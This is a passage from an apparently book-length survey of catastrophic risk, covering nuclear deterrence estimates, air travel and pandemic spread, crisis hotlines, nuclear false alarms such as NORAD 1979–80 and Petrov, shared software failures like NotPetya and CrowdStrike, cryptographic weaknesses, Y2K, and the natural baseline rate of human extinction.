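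The nuclear side is just as uncertain. An annual probability of 0.05% to 0.5% seemed reasonable for a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people, but the death toll of such a war could vary enormously. Using the first row's estimate of lives saved, these wars would have to kill an average of 2.1 billion people each to cancel the benefit if the annual probability is 0.05%, but only 210 million if it is 0.5%. Whether deterrence has saved lives on balance could therefore depend on how much soot would rise from burning cities, which is disputed.

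The two kinds of war also overlap. A great war that deterrence fails to prevent would probably be between nuclear powers, and the losing side might use its nuclear weapons. In the first row, the chance of such a war is 1 in 200 a year. If one in ten of those wars turned nuclear and killed 2 billion people, the extra deaths would cancel more than nine-tenths of the benefit, even without counting accidental nuclear wars.

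Even if deterrence saves lives on average, it adds a risk of global catastrophe. On the first row's figures, with a 1 in 3,000 yearly chance of nuclear war, deterrence saves a net 383,000 expected lives a year but adds a 3% chance per century of a war that kills 2 billion people, a quarter of the world's population. A war that kills 70 million people, by comparison, kills less than 1%.

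## How aviation and communication networks spread and contain catastrophes

Nuclear deterrence relies on aircraft and missiles that can reach an enemy's cities within hours or minutes. Aircraft deliver vaccines and relief food, but they also carry infected travelers between continents before anyone knows the travelers are ill. Messages travel faster than aircraft, so news of an outbreak can arrive before the disease does.

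### Why infected travelers are hard to stop

In 1918, sailing from London to Sydney took about six weeks. Influenza symptoms usually appear about two days after infection, so a passenger infected at the dock would typically fall ill at sea, and port doctors could quarantine the ship when it arrived. Flying the same route now takes about a day. The original strain of COVID-19 took about five days to cause symptoms, so most people infected just before a flight felt well when they landed.

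Air travel also brings a disease to many places at once. One infected arrival often starts nothing, because a short chain of infections can die out by luck. Several arrivals are much more dangerous. Singer, Thompson and Bonsall (2021), in *The effect of the definition of ‘pandemic’ on quantitative assessments*, use a standard result for this:

chance that *n* infected arrivals start an epidemic = 1 − (1/R)^*n*

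If each case infects two others on average (R = 2), one infected traveller has a 50% chance of starting an epidemic in the city where they land, and five have a 97% chance. Health workers might find and isolate all five, but they would have to do the same in every city with flights from the source. If each of 20 cities had a 90% chance of containing its cases, the chance that all 20 would succeed would be 12%.

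### Effective distance

The Black Death crossed Europe as a fairly regular wave, reaching nearby towns before distant ones. Modern epidemics do not spread this way. Soon after SARS reached Hong Kong in 2003, there were cases in Canada, the United States and Europe (Helbing, Brockmann and colleagues, 2014, *Saving Human Lives*).

Dirk Brockmann and Dirk Helbing showed in 2013, in *The hidden geometry of complex, network-driven contagion phenomena*, that the regular wave reappears if one measures distance by passenger traffic instead of kilometers. They defined the effective distance of a direct flight from airport *i* to airport *j* as:

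d(i→j) = 1 − ln P(i→j)

Here P is the share of passengers leaving *i* who fly to *j*, and ln is the natural logarithm. The distance along a route with stops is the sum of the distances of its flights, and the effective distance between two airports is the smallest total among all possible routes. The chance of following a whole route is the product of the shares along it, and logarithms turn that product into a sum. The 1 adds a penalty for each extra flight.

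Suppose 98% of the passengers leaving airport A fly to B, a large hub, and the other 2% fly to C. Half of the passengers leaving B fly to A and half to C.

| Route | Calculation | Effective distance |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1 − ln 0.98 | 1.02 |
| B to C | 1 − ln 0.50 | 1.69 |
| A to C, direct | 1 − ln 0.02 | 4.91 |
| A to C, through B | 1.02 + 1.69 | 2.71 |

The effective distance from A to C is therefore 2.71, and an epidemic that starts in A will probably reach C through the hub, even if A and C are neighboring cities. Effective distance also depends on the direction of travel, and is 1.02 from A to B but 1.69 from B to A.

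*Airline transportation and arrival time of international disease spread*, a study of COVID-19, explains that the expected arrival time is the effective distance divided by a speed that depends on the disease. Nobody knows that speed at the start of an outbreak, but it should be about the same for every destination, so the distances still show which cities should expect cases first.

These predictions are less accurate than they first seemed. Jamieson-Lane and Blasius (2020), in *Calculation of Epidemic Arrival Time Distributions using Branching processes*, compared several such measures with the arrival dates of SARS in 2003 and influenza in 2009. The predicted and actual dates were correlated, but with much more scatter than earlier papers had reported. One flaw is that effective distance counts only the single best route. In one of their simulations, an epidemic could reach one place through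 a single intermediate stop and another through any of 80 stops that together carried the same amount of traffic. The epidemic took equally long on average to reach each place, but effective distance puts the second much farther away.

### Ships in 1918 and jets in 2003 and 2020

The deadly second wave of the 1918 influenza appeared in late August in Brest, Freetown and Boston, ports connected by wartime shipping. In February 2003, a doctor infected with SARS stayed at a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the disease to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada within days. Thailand confirmed the first case of COVID-19 outside China on 13 January 2020, and 114 countries had reported cases by 11 March.

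Jets have sped up pandemics less than one might expect. *Global Mobility and the Threat of Pandemics* (Clemens and Ginn, 2020) measured how long each of five pandemics took, after its first case abroad, to reach countries containing half the population outside its country of origin.

| Pandemic | Time to reach countries with half the population |
|---|---|
| 1889 influenza | under 8 weeks |
| 1918 influenza, second wave | 2–3 weeks |
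| 1957 influenza | 6 weeks |
| 2009 influenza | 2–3 weeks |
| COVID-19 | 5 weeks |

The comparison probably understates the effect of jets. It counts India as reached when the first case appears in one port, but in 1918 the virus still had to travel inland by train and on foot. Troop movements also made 1918 unusual, and a milder wave had already spread widely that spring. Still, the times differ by only about six weeks, even though international tourist arrivals alone rose sixtyfold between 1950 and 2019.

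The likely reason is exponential growth. Early in an epidemic, cases can double every few days, so even a small number of travelers will soon include someone infected. Clemens and Ginn derive an approximate formula for the delay that a country gains by cutting travel:

delay = −ln(1 − share of travel cut) ÷ daily growth rate of the epidemic

For an influenza that grows by about 18% a day, halving travel delays its spread by 3.9 days, which is exactly one doubling time. Cutting travel by 90% delays it by 12.8 days, and cutting travel by 99% delays it by 25.6 days.

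### Evidence on slowing travel

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States grounded civilian flights for several days, and many people avoided flying for months. *Empirical Evidence for the Effect of Airline Travel on Inter-Regional Influenza Spread* (Brownstein, Wolfe and Mandl, 2006) used this as a natural experiment. International passenger numbers fell by 27%, and deaths from influenza and pneumonia peaked on 2 March 2002, 13 days later than average. There was no such delay in France, which had no flight ban.

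Influenza also took 16 days to spread across the United States that winter, 68% longer than in the previous two seasons. This slower spread is weaker evidence than the late peak, because influenza had taken 24 to 26 days to spread in the late 1990s and still took about 15 days in the years after 2002. But the evidence from the late peak also rests on only one of the nine winters that Brownstein and colleagues studied.

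Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues (2020) modeled the travel ban that China imposed on Wuhan on 23 January 2020. They estimated that the ban delayed the epidemic elsewhere in mainland China by only three to five days, because infected people had already left for other cities. The ban had a larger effect abroad, reducing exported cases by nearly 80% until mid-February. But even a lasting 90% cut in travel to and from China did little in the model unless people also reduced transmission within their communities by at least half.

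Ana Mateus and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about influenza in a 2014 review of 23 studies. International travel restrictions delayed epidemics by a few days to four months but prevented less than 3% of cases. Most of the studies were simulations, so their agreement partly reflects shared assumptions.

Clemens and Ginn tested the idea by comparing countries' travel levels before the 2009 influenza pandemic. Countries with half as many incoming trips had their first case about 12 days later, a longer delay than the formula predicts. Countries with few visitors may also have been slower to notice their first case. Later arrival was not consistently associated with fewer deaths in any of the four influenza pandemics they studied. Once a virus is spreading locally, people mostly catch it from other residents, so a few more infected travelers make little difference.

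Delaying a disease's arrival saves lives if people use the time to prepare, or if the delay lasts until there is a vaccine. American Samoa closed its ports in 1918 and had no influenza deaths, while the disease killed about a fifth of the population of neighboring Western Samoa after a ship from Auckland docked there. In 2020 New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners and quarantined returning residents for two weeks. It kept deaths in 2020 and 2021 at or below the normal level, and most people had been vaccinated by the time COVID-19 spread widely there in 2022.

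Both places were islands that closed early and almost completely. A ten-region model by Singer and colleagues may explain why the same policy is harder elsewhere. Any cut in travel lowers the chance of a pandemic if the regions are connected only through a hub, but if they all have frequent direct links, travel has to fall to almost nothing before the chance changes much.

### Could frequent travel protect people?

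Robin Thompson and colleagues argued in 2019 that frequent travel might make a severe pandemic less likely. Many pathogens have mild and deadly strains, and catching one strain can give some immunity to another. If travel spreads a mild strain around the world first, fewer people will be susceptible to a deadly one that appears later. They suggested that this might help explain why no pandemic in the century after 1918 had been as severe as that year's.

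The model needs the mild strain to come first and infect a large share of people, and it needs the resulting immunity to work well against the deadly strain. An equation from Singer and colleagues shows how strong the immunity has to be:

R of the deadly strain after the mild one = (1 − strength of cross-immunity × share already infected) × its original R

Suppose the mild strain has an R of 2, so it eventually infects about 80% of people, and the deadly strain has an R of 3. If infection with the mild strain gives 50% protection against the deadly one, the deadly strain's R falls from 3 to 1.8, and a large epidemic is still possible. Protection has to exceed about 84% to bring R below 1. In the paper's simulations, more travel generally made a pandemic more likely, but the increase was smaller when cross-immunity was strong.

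Some historical evidence supports the effect. John Barry and colleagues found in 2008 that soldiers and civilians who had caught influenza in the spring of 1918 were much less likely to fall ill in the deadly autumn wave. In the 2009 influenza pandemic, many older people had some protection because they had been exposed to related viruses decades earlier. *How host mobility patterns shape antigenic escape during viral-immune co-evolution* (2024) also finds, using a model, that a virus that keeps mutating to escape immunity survives best at intermediate levels of travel and is less likely to survive in strongly connected populations.

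Travel could instead favor deadlier strains. A strain that kills quickly normally runs out of people to infect nearby. Medical Xpress (2014) describes a model from the New England Complex Systems Institute in which long-distance travel lets such a strain reach new hosts before it dies out locally. The article applied this to the Ebola epidemic then under way in West Africa. Infected passengers flew to Nigeria and the United States that year, but each country stopped the outbreak after a handful of further cases. Ebola patients spread the virus mainly when they are visibly ill, so hospitals could isolate them in time.

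COVID-19 is strong evidence against relying on cross-immunity. Related coronaviruses that cause colds had circulated worldwide for decades, but they gave people too little protection to prevent the pandemic. Immunity from earlier infections did reduce deaths from later variants, but the first strain was not mild, and millions of people died as populations acquired that immunity. Thompson and colleagues may well be right about influenza, which keeps returning in related forms, but their argument gives little reason to expect protection from a virus that is new to humans or designed to evade existing immunity.

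### Warnings, genomes and supplies

Telegraphs let warnings arrive before diseases that traveled by ship and train. In late 1889, newspapers in London and New York reported the influenza in St Petersburg weeks before it reached their own cities. From 1925, the League of Nations ran an office in Singapore that collected reports of plague, cholera and smallpox from Asian ports by telegraph and broadcast them in a weekly radio bulletin. Port officials who received the bulletin knew which ships to inspect.

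Governments can suppress this information, though. Censors in most of the countries at war played down the 1918 influenza, and the disease became known as the Spanish flu partly because newspapers in neutral Spain reported it freely. SARS began in southern China in November 2002, but China did not report it to WHO until February 2003. By then, a doctor had asked about rumors of deaths in Guangzhou on ProMED, an email network for outbreak reports that scientists founded in 1994.

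Outside alerts came much sooner in the COVID-19 pandemic. ProMED reported unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, and WHO asked China for details within two days. On 11 January 2020 the Australian virologist Edward Holmes posted the virus's genome online for Zhang Yongzhen, whose laboratory in Shanghai had finished sequencing it on 5 January. Chinese officials had told laboratories not to publish results without permission.

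The published genome let scientists abroad start work without a sample of the virus. German researchers had a test ready within days. The American company Moderna finalized its vaccine design on 13 January and gave the first trial dose on 16 March. Waiting for a physical sample could have delayed this work by weeks, so the case for publishing a genome immediately is very strong. But even such fast work could not contain the virus, which had probably been spreading for over a month before the first alert.

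Aircraft are much better at delivering vaccines than food. In 2020 the International Air Transport Association estimated that one dose for each of 7.8 billion people would fill 8,000 Boeing 747s, or about a million doses per plane. A jet carrying 100 tonnes of grain can feed 200,000 people for one day, at half a kilogram each. A bulk carrier with 50,000 tonnes carries as much as 500 such flights, so ships and trains have to carry most of the food in a large famine.

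Airlifts matter most where other routes are closed. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948–49, American and British aircraft supplied more than two million people with food and coal for most of a year. The airlift took about 278,000 flights. It worked partly because its sponsors were rich and the Soviet air force did not shoot the planes down, and few starving cities have had either advantage.

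### Bombers and missiles

Before aircraft, an army usually had to defeat the opposing army to attack the cities behind it. Bombers could fly over the front. In 1937 British planners expected a German air campaign to kill 600,000 people in Britain within 60 days. The raids of 1940–41 killed about 43,000 in eight months. Bombing worldwide during the Second World War killed perhaps a million civilians or somewhat more, roughly 2% of the war's dead. The planners had overestimated conventional bombs, which were inaccurate and needed huge fleets to deliver.

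Nuclear weapons removed the need for huge fleets of aircraft, but they still depended on flight. In 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft and that an enemy could bring one into a port by boat. Without long-range aircraft, nuclear bombs would still endanger coastal cities, but it is hard to see how anyone could use them to destroy hundreds of inland cities in a day. Much of the danger from nuclear war therefore depends on aviation as well as on the bomb itself.

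Later aircraft and missiles shortened the time leaders have to decide how to respond to an attack. The bomber that attacked Hiroshima flew for about six hours. Intercontinental missiles, which both superpowers had by 1960, take about 30 minutes, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take 10 to 15. A government can recall a bomber in flight but not a missile. Detecting and confirming an attack takes up some of this time, so an American president might have ten minutes or less to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before they are hit. Submarines reduce this pressure because they can retaliate later, but the United States and Russia still keep land-based missiles ready to launch on warning.

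### The crisis hotline

Diplomatic messages were dangerously slow by comparison. During the Cuban missile crisis, a letter from Khrushchev to Kennedy took about 12 hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador in Washington sent his coded reports to Moscow by commercial telegram, and a messenger on a bicycle collected them. Khrushchev announced the removal of the missiles on public radio, partly to save time.

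The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963, and it opened that August. It was a teleprinter link rather than the red telephone shown in films, and it ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit as a backup. Written messages gave translators time to get the wording right and helped keep leaders from answering in anger.

The hotline's first serious test was the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbors in June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, the United States sent aircraft toward it and used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the aircraft were intervening in the war. Nobody can show that the message prevented a clash, but a hotline costs so little that it would be worth having even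 if it rarely prevented one.

Other rivals have since set up their own hotlines. The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 stopped after a senior Pakistani officer called his Indian counterpart, though American diplomats had also been pressing both sides to stop. A hotline helps only if both governments want to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, its defense secretary asked for a call with China's defense minister, but China refused.

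## Digital computing as a source of failures and as a defense

An American president with ten minutes to respond to a missile attack would have to trust what computers showed. Computing usually affects catastrophic risk in this indirect way, through the weapons, power grids and weather services that depend on it. Sometimes one machine has served both sides. In 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney made the first computer weather forecasts on ENIAC, whose first program had been for the hydrogen bomb. (A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to calculate.)

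Physicists wanted computers to design the hydrogen bomb because heat, radiation and pressure inside it change simultaneously, within about a millionth of a second. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union had weaker computers and tested a comparable design three years later, so computing probably made the weapon available a few years earlier but wasn't essential to it. Software later became part of the decision to use these weapons, because nobody could combine satellite and radar data by hand within minutes.

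### American false alarms in 1979 and 1980

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes the American warning system of the time. Satellites looked for the heat of rocket engines, and radars then tracked the missiles. The two methods relied on different physical effects, so the same error was unlikely to affect both. NORAD, the US–Canadian air defense command in Colorado, analyzed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including the Pentagon's command center and the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

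Officers held 78 conferences in 1979 about signals that might have been an attack on North America. Very few went further, but one did in October, when a radar mistook a falling piece of a rocket for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, said the phone call about it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes," according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

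On 9 November 1979, a computer test that simulated a Soviet attack got onto NORAD's live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that the same attack appeared at all four command posts. The matching screens didn't confirm the attack, because they all showed the output of one computer. But officers could also see data straight from the sensors, and the radars showed none of the more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on NORAD's display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown reported to President Carter that officers noticed the mismatch within 60 seconds and judged the alarm false in under six minutes (*NORAD False Alarm*, Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979).

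By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, the latter without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts conflict on how the nuclear forces responded. Brown wrote that nobody had raised their alert level, but the Union of Concerned Scientists reports that bomber crews went to their planes. According to a later National Security Archive publication, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way, which is hard to reconcile with the six minutes Brown gave. Brown was reassuring a president after an embarrassing mistake, so his account may make the incident look less serious than it was.

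The June 1980 alarms came from a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June the chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. Hart and Goldwater tell what followed:

- At 2:26 a.m. the Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more.
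- Its officers called NORAD, whose own screens were clear. NORAD had no way to see what it was sending out.
- The duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's screen showed a different attack.
- Within minutes all the posts concluded that the data were false, because the sensors had detected nothing and the numbers made no sense.

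Three days later NORAD ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault. The false warnings came back, and the crews started their engines again.

The random fault of 1980 was easier to recognize as a false alarm than the realistic simulated attack of 1979. NORAD afterwards changed the message format and checked outgoing messages for errors. It also moved software testing to a separate site, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by congressional auditors. The auditors called both kinds of failure preventable and wrote that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis." Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the country close to nuclear war. Both judgments can be right, since a diplomatic crisis can occur without bringing a country close to nuclear war.

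Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, came closest to passing a false alarm to the president. After a call reporting 2,200 Soviet missiles, he was a minute from phoning Carter when he learned in another call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, and Kimball (2019) to June 1980.

### Petrov and the Soviet satellites

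Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command. A satellite system that had entered service that year reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very tense.

The likely cause was sunlight reflected off high clouds. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana had lined up so that the clouds could reflect sunlight into the satellite's sensors, where it resembled rocket flames. The year after the false alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using a second satellite to watch the same missile fields from another angle.

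The satellites could give Soviet leaders perhaps 30 minutes of warning, while ground radars could give 15. Petrov decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, according to an interview quoted in Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013). His main reason was that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the radars showed nothing, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes. The lack of a radar detection was weak evidence at first, because the radars could not have detected real missiles until several minutes later. If the clouds had produced 50 false launches instead of five, Petrov would have lost his main reason for thinking the alarm was false.

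*Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (Podvig, 2003) gives good reasons to doubt that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though he often gets credit for it. Soviet planners never made launching on warning their main option. They expected hours or days of rising tension before any nuclear war, and they were confident that enough weapons would survive a small attack to retaliate. Petrov's superiors would therefore have had to make several more mistakes to start a nuclear war. But Podvig and his co-authors had earlier written that it is unclear who could have ordered a launch that night, so the remaining danger is hard to judge.

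Scott Sagan worries that the errors behind the American alarms could have had much worse consequences during a crisis. The three episodes occurred within about four years. If such alarms continued at random at that rate, a two-week crisis like the one over Cuba would have about a 3% chance of including one. The chance could be lower because those years were unusually bad, but crises also put extra strain on equipment and people.

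### When the backups share a flaw

Officers could tell that the American alarms were false because the sensors did not share the display's fault. In a common-mode failure, by contrast, many systems fail together because they share a component or flaw. Suppose each of three backups fails on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, all three fail together on one day in a million. If a shared flaw also disables all three on one day in 1,000, they fail together about 1,000 times as often, and a fourth backup with the same flaw would hardly help.

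On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya hit the shipping company Maersk. Russian military hackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian firms used, and sent out NotPetya through the program's updates. It spread between computers without any action by their users and permanently scrambled their data. Maersk kept about 150 copies of the directory that controlled its network, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg. The copies were on connected servers, and NotPetya destroyed all of them except one in Ghana, which survived because a power cut had taken its server offline. Maersk reinstalled 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. The White House estimated total damage worldwide at $10 billion.

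On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, with no attacker involved. The update made the software look for a 21st value in a list of 20. Because the software runs in the most privileged part of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but the machines had already crashed, and many could not stay on long enough to download the repair, so technicians had to fix them one at a time. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of Windows systems running its software were back online within a week. Delta Air Lines canceled around 7,000 flights over five days, and hospitals postponed operations.

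Fewer than 1% of Windows computers crashed, but the disruption was large because many airlines, banks and hospitals had bought the same product to protect themselves.

### How far these failures were from mass death

No known computer failure has come close to killing a million people, unless one counts the nuclear false alarms. In August 2003, a software bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room, and operators missed the early signs of a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated about 90 extra deaths from the blackout in New York City. Hannah Neprash and colleagues estimated that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021.

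People can usually work around a failed computer for a few days. After hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and restored it by hand within six hours. The danger would be far greater if an attack destroyed large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace, or if a region lost water and food deliveries for weeks. Such an outage could plausibly kill a million people, but how well people would cope is untested.

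### Shared dependence on cryptography

A shared flaw may affect a large part of the internet. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses have always existed, and because they are in the underlying mathematics, a normal software patch can't remove them. Users have to switch to different algorithms.

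Cryptography keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Proving the sender probably matters more for large disasters, because computers use digital signatures to reject fake software updates. Someone who could forge those signatures might be able to repeat NotPetya without first breaking into a supplier. The companies have not named the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether signatures are at risk. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Those two families protect much of the web.

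According to the joint statement, the findings "aren't an immediate threat to the public" and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Both companies nevertheless moved up their own switch to those standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that US agencies also saw no "immediate and widespread threat," but that the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the change.

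A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca shows why a distant threat can call for quick action. Secrets are in danger if:

years needed to switch + years the data must stay secret > years until an attack works

If switching to quantum-resistant encryption takes five years and medical records must stay secret for ten, a quantum attack that becomes practical in 12 years will expose some of them. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. Once everyone uses the new standards, a flaw in them could also affect everyone. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, therefore argues that readiness means being able to change algorithms, which seems right.

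### Measured gains

The best-documented improvement is in weather forecasting. In "The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction" (2015), Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet reported that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about a day of lead time per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Forecasters divide the atmosphere into boxes, estimate the current weather in each using satellites and other instruments, and calculate how it will change. They repeat the calculation with slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain the result is.

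The average error in three-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane tracks fell from more than 600 kilometers in the 1970s to under 200. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put into service an AI model that beat its physics-based model by up to 20% on some measures. The AI model was trained on decades of weather data that physics-based models had helped reconstruct, so it does not fully replace them.

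Better forecasts help explain why cyclone deaths in Bangladesh have fallen. But even Cyclone Bhola killed well under a million people, so most of the lives that forecasts save would not have been lost in mass-death events.

Asteroid tracking deals with a much larger possible event. Software compares telescope images, picks out points that move, and calculates their orbits for the next century. Astronomers have found about 95% of the near-Earth asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometers wide, and none of those is on course to hit Earth in that time. Toby Ord puts the chance of such an impact in an average century at about 1 in 6,000. Only the undiscovered 5% still count, so the chance for the next century is:

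1/6,000 × 0.05 = 1/120,000

The search showed that this century is safer than average, though it did not change any asteroid's path. It would also give people time to try to deflect an asteroid headed for Earth. Astronomers have found a much smaller share of the smaller asteroids that could destroy a city, including under half of those wider than 140 meters.

In medicine, computers made it practical to assemble genomes from millions of short fragments. The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to under $1,000 by the early 2020s. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in two days, using years of earlier laboratory work on related viruses as well as these tools. Trials and manufacturing took most of the following 11 months, so faster design would have saved at most two days. The same tools could help someone engineer a pathogen.

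Computer models also revealed dangers nobody could have measured in advance. In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 2.3°C, a little below today's likely range. Zeke Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 and found that 14 matched later warming once they allowed for differences between assumed and actual emissions. Warming has continued despite these projections. Models of nuclear winter appeared in 1983, and Mikhail Gorbachev later said they had encouraged him to seek arms cuts, although he also had economic and political reasons.

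### Comparing the gains with the dangers

Most of the defensive gains have numbers attached, while most of the dangers are near misses or dependence that has not yet led to disaster. This makes computing look safer than it may be. Tracking large asteroids lowered the estimated chance of an impact this century by about 0.016 percentage points. The chance of a nuclear war that kills at least 10 million people is probably 5% or more per century. If faulty warning computers account for even one-hundredth of that 5%, they add 0.05 percentage points, about three times what asteroid tracking removed. (The events differ in size, so this is only a rough comparison.)

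That one-hundredth is a guess, and warning systems also reduce risk. Satellites can show a nervous government that nobody has attacked it, and a country confident it would be warned of an attack has less reason to strike first. The danger of nuclear weapons can't be blamed on a 46-cent chip, and the net effect of computing on nuclear risk could go either way. Computing clearly helps with storms and other regional disasters, though satellites, radio and public spending share the credit.

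### The year 2000 problem

Judging prevention is even harder when the feared disaster doesn't happen. To save memory, many early programs stored years as two digits, so software could mistake 2000 for 1900. Russian officers sat with American officers in Colorado over the New Year in case missile warning screens failed. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion or more checking and repairing their systems, and very little went wrong.

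Suppose a quiet New Year had a 95% chance if the danger was real and the repairs worked, and a 99% chance if experts had exaggerated the danger. Someone who initially thought these two explanations equally likely should still give the first a 49% probability after a quiet night. The outcome alone is therefore almost no evidence of whether the money was well spent.

Comparing places that prepared differently is more informative. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that much of the Y2K work was unnecessary, because countries and small businesses that had done little also had few problems. This is good evidence against the worst predictions. But many of these countries and businesses relied less on computers, and they benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. They could also fix minor faults afterwards, which would have been much riskier for a power grid.

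Some faults were real. Several years before 2000, shops' card readers rejected cards that were due to expire that year. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May 2000. Repairs probably prevented many failures of this size, but there is little evidence that they prevented a catastrophe.

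## Whether total catastrophic risk has risen since 1900

Whether total catastrophic risk has risen since 1900 depends on the size of event. Famines and epidemics kill a much smaller share of the population than they did in 1900, when they killed millions of people in bad years. But the United States and Russia now have weapons that could kill a tenth of humanity, which no country had in 1900. For extinction, the answer also depends on how dangerous nature was before people had any of these technologies.

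### The natural baseline

The best evidence about natural extinction risk is that people are still here. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this fact into limits on the yearly chance. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* is at least about 200,000 years old. If natural causes had a constant yearly chance μ of ending the species, then:

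chance of surviving *t* years = e^(−μ*t*)

If the yearly risk of human extinction had been 1 in 14,000, humanity would have had a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the real risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, humanity would have had a 10% chance of lasting this long. The real risk is probably below that too, but this conclusion is much weaker. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species, is about 2 million years old, and using this longer record makes the limit ten times lower.

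| Record of survival | Confidence that the risk is lower | Limit per year | Limit per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Almost certain | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | Likely | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 |
| Genus *Homo*, 2 million years | Likely | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 |

These limits cover all natural causes, including any that scientists haven't discovered, which a sum of separate estimates for asteroids, volcanoes and so on could miss. The true risk may be far smaller than these upper limits.

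The limit on natural extinction risk based on the survival of the genus Homo needs the most caution, because most human species died out and living people descend from a line that survived. Still, it roughly fits other evidence. The typical species of human or close relative lasted about 970,000 years, after correction for gaps in the fossil record. Asteroids more than 5 kilometers wide hit Earth about once every 6 million years, and mass extinctions have occurred about once every 30 million. By one estimate, very large volcanic eruptions happen every 17,000 years, but people in South Africa thrived before and after the enormous Toba eruption 74,000 years ago.

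### Survivorship bias

Only a species that has survived can study its own past. If a species needed 200,000 years to develop science, all its scientists would find that it had survived for at least that long, however dangerous the world was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested four models of how a species gets to that point: one lucky step, one step that becomes more likely over time, several steps in sequence, or a fixed amount of time. In the first model, even an extremely unlikely step weakens the limit of 1 in 87,000 only to about 1 in 53,000, and the limit of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

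In a very dangerous world, the few species that develop science must do so early. Suppose a species typically dies out after 1,000 years but would typically need a million years to develop science. The rare species that succeeds will usually have taken about 1,000 years, so its scientists would find that their species has a short history, unlike the long one that human scientists find.

This argument fails if science always takes nearly the same time to develop, say 195,000 years, because then nobody can develop it early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider that implausible, and they are probably right, because the timing of earlier advances evidently varied a lot. People in parts of Africa made art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

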